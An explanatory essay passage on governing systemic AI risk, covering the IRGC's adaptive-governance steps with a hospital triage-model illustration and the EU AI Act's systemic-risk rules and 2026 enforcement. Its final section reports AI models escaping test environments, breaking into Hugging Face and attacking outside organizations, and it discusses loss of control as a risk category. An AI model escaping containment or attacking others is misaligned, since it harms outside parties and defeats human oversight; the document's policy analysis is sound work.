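An organization can also start at Step 5 if a shift is imminent or already under way. If the model began to misrank patients across the country tonight, the service would switch it off, call in extra staff and study the system later. The IRGC is inconsistent about which steps to skip, giving Steps 1–3 in one place and Steps 1–4 in another. The difference matters because the service develops its fallback in Step 4. Starting at Step 5 works best for an organization that went through the earlier steps before a shift was imminent.

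In Step 6, the leaders choose among the options, test them and put them into practice. The IRGC advises a robust choice, one that works acceptably in several scenarios or leaves room to change course. Practising work without the model is robust because it helps with an outage, a shared error or a supplier's bankruptcy, while a second supplier may not help with a shared error. The IRGC also recommends small trials, and cites the health insurance exchanges that Massachusetts and other US states tried out before the national reform. Five hospitals could work without the model for one day a month to test the estimate of 600.

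The service commits in advance to Step 7, monitoring the results and revising the strategy. The most useful figure to monitor is the number of patients staff can assess on practice days. If that falls from 770 to 700, the backlog from a three-day outage would take nine days to clear, and the service can respond before a real outage happens. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a review every three or six months that covers incidents, near misses, model updates, dependence on suppliers and changes in how much the AI does on its own.

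### Choosing a strategy

The IRGC groups the measures an organization can take into three strategies: supporting the system's ability to organize itself, intervening in the system, and preparing for crises. Intervention comes in four forms. An organization can combine the strategies or move from one to another as a shift gets closer. The examples in the right-hand column continue the illustration.

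| Strategy | Meaning | Example in the health service |
|---|---|---|
| Support self-organization | Help the parts adjust and recover without central control | Hospitals agree among themselves where to send patients |
| Intervene: prevention | Make a regime shift less likely | Keep staff in practice |
| Intervene: mitigation | Reduce a known cause of harm | Correct errors in the model |
| Intervene: adaptation | Preserve vital functions under new conditions | Reorganize hospitals that can no longer work without AI |
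| Intervene: transformation | Move the system to a better state | Let every hospital switch freely between models |
| Prepare for crises | Plan for emergencies and recovery | Rehearse switching off the model nationwide |

The IRGC prefers self-organization where it works, but warns that a system may settle into a state its managers don't want. If every hospital sends its patients to the one with the shortest queue, that hospital soon has the longest queue. Prevention can also backfire. Higher dykes make people feel safe enough to build on the flood plain, so the losses are greater when a dyke fails. Hospitals with a more reliable model could likewise decide that they no longer need staff who can work without it. As an example of successful preparation, the IRGC cites the plans for failures of critical infrastructure that authorities made after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which were in place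 when Harvey and Irma struck in 2017.

When to act on each cause of a danger depends on how quickly that cause responds. In the IRGC's fisheries example, cutting fishing can avert a collapse in less than a decade, but restoring damaged shorelines takes about four decades to have the same effect. The health service might replace a supplier within months but need years to rebuild lost skills, so it would have to protect the skills first, even though the supplier looks like the more urgent problem.

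### Planned adaptive governance

The IRGC wants organizations to expect the evidence to change, whichever strategy they choose. Under planned adaptive governance, rule-makers design rules from the start to be revised. They schedule reviews, monitor how well the current rules work, and fund research to inform the reviews. The IRGC says that few rules combine all three. In the health service, the research might examine how often the two models fail on the same patients. Without this research, a review would have to rely largely on the suppliers' own figures.

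The IRGC's precedents include air-quality standards, flood management in the Netherlands and the European Medicines Agency's adaptive licensing of new drugs. Under adaptive licensing, the agency first approves a promising drug for a small group of patients, usually people with few other treatments. The manufacturer collects more data as doctors use the drug, and the agency widens, narrows or withdraws its approval based on the results.

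A health service could introduce AI in the same way, starting with a few hospitals or less serious cases. Unlike a drug, though, an AI model can change between reviews, because the company can update it overnight. Side effects also rarely spread from one patient to the next, so the drug precedent shows that regulators can build revision into an approval, but it doesn't show that revision can stop harm from spreading through a system.

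The IRGC acknowledges that planned revision creates difficulties for companies with long-term investments and for legislatures that cannot change laws often. Later scholars still recommend it for AI. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulators should treat new rules as provisional, and *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes adding clauses that trigger an automatic reassessment, so that outdated rules don't remain in force through inertia.

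Schweizer and Juhola focus more on who takes part in these decisions. They start from an older IRGC framework, whose steps are to define the problem, assess the risk, evaluate it and manage it. They add an analysis at three levels: the system that produces the risk, the institutions around it, and the public controversy about it. In the health service, these levels would be the hospitals and their model, the regulators and contracts, and the dispute over whether a machine should rank patients at all.

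They also propose five principles. Reflection means people keep questioning their assumptions, including where they drew the system's boundary, and iteration means repeating the analysis as things change. Inclusion gives affected people a part in the decisions, transparency lets outsiders see the reasons for them, and accountability means someone answers for the measures taken.

The case for inclusion rests on ambiguity, which arises when the same data are compatible with more than one policy. When Covid vaccines were scarce, most countries vaccinated the oldest people first, but they could have started with people of any age who had weak immune systems. A health service would face a similar choice between a faster AI model and one that misses fewer rare illnesses. Schweizer and Juhola suggest that Germany could have held citizens' assemblies in the lull between the first two waves of the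 pandemic. The health service could likewise settle its priorities before a model fails, because it could not hold an assembly during an outage.

### How well this works for AI

Adaptive governance relies on learning from mistakes, but some mistakes leave no chance to try again. The IRGC recognizes this problem when it explains why people underestimate systemic risks. It recommends using simulations where real errors would be very damaging or irreversible, trying strategies on a small scale first, and making robust choices.

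For the health service this is a good answer, because a practice day is easy to run and the staff can turn the model back on at any time. But small trials often miss failures that arise from links among many parts. If five hospitals send patients elsewhere, other hospitals will have room for them, so the trial won't reveal the shortage that would occur if a hundred did so at once. A simulation can include all hundred hospitals, but only the links its designers thought of. For an AI system that might escape human control, the trial could itself be the irreversible mistake, so robustness would require not running it until other evidence showed that people could contain the system.

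Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue for acting early, on incomplete evidence, when a risk could spread quickly. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread, when little is known about it. Delay can multiply the damage, while the burden of early safeguards often grows only linearly. If harm doubles every month, a six-month wait for better evidence makes it 64 times as large. The argument applies only to harms that grow in this way, and regulators would also have to judge early whether a harm will do so. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to others and whether feedback could amplify a failure.

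Scheduled reviews may also be too slow. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If the time horizon doubled every four months, for example, it would grow about 1.7-fold between quarterly reviews, 2.8-fold between half-yearly reviews and eightfold between annual ones.

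METR's estimates of the doubling time seem fairly robust for its largely software-based tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is less clear how far the trend carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it would only delay the problem if AI improved equally fast at real work. But Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's figure grew far more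 slowly than the extrapolations.

Hospitals' dependence on a model probably changes more slowly than the model's abilities, because that dependence also involves contracts, staff and habits. Quarterly reviews may therefore be enough to track the dependence, while a major new ability calls for its own review. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its highest rating for keeping up with technology to policies under which specific advances trigger a review. A list of triggers will miss advances that nobody foresaw, which is why Kolt and colleagues see advantages in leaving regulators some discretion. They add that manual oversight may not keep up, so regulators may need automated oversight, which has its own risks.

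Faster reviews are of little use if the reviewers lack the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check much of the reasoning. One remedy would be to let a regulator see the full evidence in confidence.

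The IRGC addresses individual organizations, but nobody owns the whole AI system. The health service's navigator can negotiate with suppliers but cannot tell an AI company how to train its models or stop banks and power companies from relying on the same model. The IRGC recommends collaboration and cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments, with input from industry, phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That example also shows the limits of the seven steps, since the solution required an agreement among states. The steps can reduce an organization's own exposure, but they cannot replace rules that bind everyone. Schweizer and Juhola favor networks that connect several levels of government with other groups, but concede that accountability for systemic risks is difficult to establish and even harder to enforce.

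The IRGC also says that mitigation is rarely suitable for complex systemic risks. It still wants mitigation among an organization's tools, and considers it worthwhile where the cause is easy to identify and other risks do not interfere much. AI developers' safety policies rely heavily on mitigation at the source, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and blocking harmful requests. Misuse of one model to make a biological weapon fits the IRGC's conditions fairly well. Hospitals' growing dependence on AI does not, because a model that passes every safety test can still stop working and leave them helpless. Developers are right to put safeguards first for dangers that come from a single model, but those safeguards do not protect the organizations that depend on it.

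There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Schweizer and Juhola acknowledge that few empirical studies measure the success of governance, and even fewer do so for systemic risks. Researchers mostly have to compare forms of governance in experimental settings, such as computer models that simulate many interacting people. Schweizer and Juhola say their own framework still needs testing on real cases. The IRGC offers its precedents as examples of rules with built-in revision, but does not show that they prevented a collapse. A health service could gather some of the missing evidence by starting practice days in a few randomly chosen regions and comparing how quickly regions with and without them recover from the next real outage.

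## What the EU AI Act means by systemic risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) can impose duties on the companies that develop AI, which an organization following the IRGC's seven steps cannot do. The Act's strictest duties for AI models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risk that arises from the abilities of the most advanced AI models, whereas Renn and the IRGC use it for risk that arises from the connections between the parts of a system.

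### What the law says

The relevant chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in the AI Act's sense by its source, its impact and its spread:

- **Source:** the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.
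- **Impact:** the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- **Spread:** the risk must be able to propagate at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the users.

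A risk can meet the condition about spread without contagion. A flaw can pass down a value chain into many products without one product's failure causing another's, much as one bad batch of flour ends up in many loaves. CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, adds that the Act is based on a largely linear chain, while in practice models build on one another's outputs and one product may combine several models.

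Under Article 51, a model falls into the category if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured by benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria for that decision: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the training data, the computation used in training, the types of input and output, test results, reach among businesses, and the number of registered users.

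The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text needs 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Hacker and colleagues argue that Article 51, read together with the definition of systemic risk, covers only models that actually pose such a risk. On their reading, a highly capable model with near-perfect safeguards might not be covered.

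Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks as the AI Act defines them, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack.

Suppose the health service in the earlier illustration uses the 70-billion-parameter model in all its hospitals. The model stays below the threshold however many patients depend on it. The Commission could still designate it because of its reach, but under Annex XIII a model is presumed to have a high impact on this basis only if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, including those that rank emergency patients, apply to each system individually, regardless of how many hospitals share a model. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July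 2026 law amending the Act, postponed these rules to December 2027.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice as a way of complying with the Act. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the final version in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's chapter on systemic risk, as the Act defines it, and includes a statement by the chapter's chairs.

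Appendix 1 of that chapter repeats the conditions of the legal definition as essential characteristics and adds six contributing ones. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities or with its reach. It may develop faster than people can respond, trigger other risks or chain reactions, or be difficult or impossible to reverse. A few actors or events may also cause disproportionate harm.

Signatories have to search for risks themselves, but they must always consider four:

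- **CBRN weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

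The table compares the Act and the Code with Schweizer and Renn's five properties.

| Property | The Act | Appendix 1 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Complex causation | Absent; the risk must be specific to advanced capabilities | Interactions with other AI systems are a possible source of risk |
| Reach and cascades | Spread along the value chain | Reach and cascades are contributing characteristics |
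| Nonlinearity | Absent | Disproportionate harm is a contributing characteristic; no tipping points |
| Chance | Absent | Absent |
| Underestimation | Absent | Absent |

Recital 110, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The Code's entry on reversal, one of its contributing characteristics, resembles the path dependence that Liu and Renn describe, but these characteristics only help developers identify risks. A risk does not have to set off a cascade to be systemic under the Act, but it does have to be related to advanced capabilities.

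The two concepts therefore cover nearly opposite cases. A catastrophe caused by one very advanced model fits Renn's description badly, but it is the Act's central case. Ten hospitals that depend on one ordinary model come closer to Renn's concept but fall outside the legal one. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 are harder to classify. Cyber offence is on the Code's list, but some attackers used cheap open models, and if less advanced models were enough to carry out the attacks, the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code also lists collusion and poor coordination between AI systems among the possible sources of risk. However, each developer assesses its own models, so there may be no one responsible for assessing a group of agents from several companies as a whole.

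Neither the Act nor Appendix 1 of the Code cites Renn or the IRGC, so the resemblance does not show that they influenced the drafters. The drafters, Renn and the IRGC could all have drawn on research on financial crises, where cascades were already a standard theme.

### Criticism of the legal definition

Hacker and colleagues argue that tying systemic risk to the most advanced models is a conceptual error, because smaller or older models can also do great harm. Their examples are image models well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures of others, and outdated AI that keeps failing in banks.

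Much depends on what makes a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. If the whole category of risk had to be new, very little would qualify, since older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation. If the most advanced models merely had to share the relevant ability, almost any harm from generated text could qualify. Hacker and colleagues would like a broad reading but conclude that the law supports an intermediate one, in which the most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater than other models do. Suppose older models add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack and the newest add 0.5. That risk qualifies because of the difference. If old and new models alike wrongly reject 5% of qualified job applicants from a minority, the harm does not qualify, even if it affects millions of people. (These numbers are made up.)

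Because the Act also compares models with the most advanced ones, a model can lose its status when a competitor releases a better one, even though its own risks are unchanged. Its systemic risk in Renn's sense may instead increase, because dependence on a model may grow as it ages. The fixed threshold reduces this problem, since an old model stays above it, but the developer can contest the presumption based on that threshold.

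The definition's reference to the EU market raises another difficulty, because discrimination and environmental damage can be very serious without having much measurable effect on markets. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the wording may stem from the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonize its internal market, and propose reading "market" broadly, as a legal order that includes fundamental rights. The definition partly supports this reading, since it lists harm to fundamental rights as one way a risk can affect the market, but it still requires a separate effect on the market. Hacker and colleagues also criticize the Code for leaving discrimination and hallucinations (false model outputs presented as fact) off its list of four risks. Developers have to consider unlisted risks only if their own search identifies them.

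The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, avoids some of these problems. Its rules on systemic risk apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is, and do not require an effect on the market. The law lists systemic risks instead of defining the term: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, threats to elections and public debate, and harm to public health and minors. It also makes platforms examine how their recommendation algorithms spread content among users, whereas the AI Act is concerned with how risks pass from a model into products. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better, but they report criticism that its open-ended list lets political pressure and negotiation with the platforms decide what the term means.

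### The case for a narrow law

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter defend a narrow scope. They drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, because they think the legal definition centers on risks specific to frontier models. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They suggested, among other things, a higher threshold, a quick way for developers to contest the presumption, and criteria based on what models can do.

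Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may narrow a law's scope to spare small companies, draw a clear line, or concentrate enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. They object that the Act builds this choice into its definition of systemic risk, which implies that other models cannot cause it. They would define the risk broadly and state separately which models the duties cover. This is the better solution, and it would still allow the duties to be limited to the chairs' 5 to 15 companies.

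A narrow scope also makes sense because developers cannot manage every risk. A company can test whether its model helps people make a pathogen, but it can hardly know how much each hospital depends on that model. Health authorities are better placed to find that out.

Even the narrow duties are unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Of the 20, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

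### How far the rules can adapt

The Commission can change the threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII without a new law, although the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to object. This power is useful for planned adaptive governance, but the Commission has been slow to use it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold or the definition.

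CERRE warns that computation may become a poor measure of risk because of techniques such as distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Raising the compute threshold would exempt more ordinary models, but it could also exempt small models with dangerous abilities. Testing what models can do would help separate the ordinary models from the dangerous ones, provided that the tests are updated as models change.

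The Code is more adaptive than the threshold. Signatories run quick tests at set points during a model's development and use, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people gain access. They carry out a full assessment before release and monitor the model afterwards. They also estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far. This lets each company revise its safeguards as evidence comes in, but it does not change the Code itself.

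The chairs recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, as in the earlier example, it would grow 64-fold in two years, so the emergency updates could matter more than the regular reviews. The chairs also wanted a foresight unit in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, because they found that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

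The Digital Omnibus does not create an emergency procedure or a foresight unit. It requires the Commission to monitor codes of practice regularly but sets no interval. It also entitles the AI Office to adequate resources. The chairs had called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July.

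The Omnibus also states that codes of practice do not give signatories a presumption of conformity with the law, contrary to Hacker and colleagues' account. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, and of AI built into very large platforms. One authority can therefore examine both the model and the platform that spreads its output, which makes some of the links that matter in Renn's account easier to see.

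### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office can now ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The first big test concerns models that escaped from test environments over the summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report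 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act therefore does not apply to the summer's tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, points out that the Act is product legislation, centred on placing products on the market, and says there is no consensus on how it treats models still in testing. The Commission says the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an escape in May, which suggests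 that the Commission does not regard testing as exempt.

The exception for real-world testing may not settle whether the exemption covers escapes, because a company whose model escapes did not intend to test it in the real world. If the exemption does cover them, the duties would begin only at release, although a model can harm outsiders before then. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which extends risk assessment to the period before release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot close a gap in the law.

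Individual developers' models carried out the reported break-ins, and the reports describe no chain of failures. As possible cases of loss of control, the break-ins therefore fit the AI Act's definition of systemic risk much better than Renn's. To detect a cascade, regulators would also need to connect incidents that look minor individually. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of incident reporting under the Act and under a Californian law. It identified as a gap the lack of any mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold.
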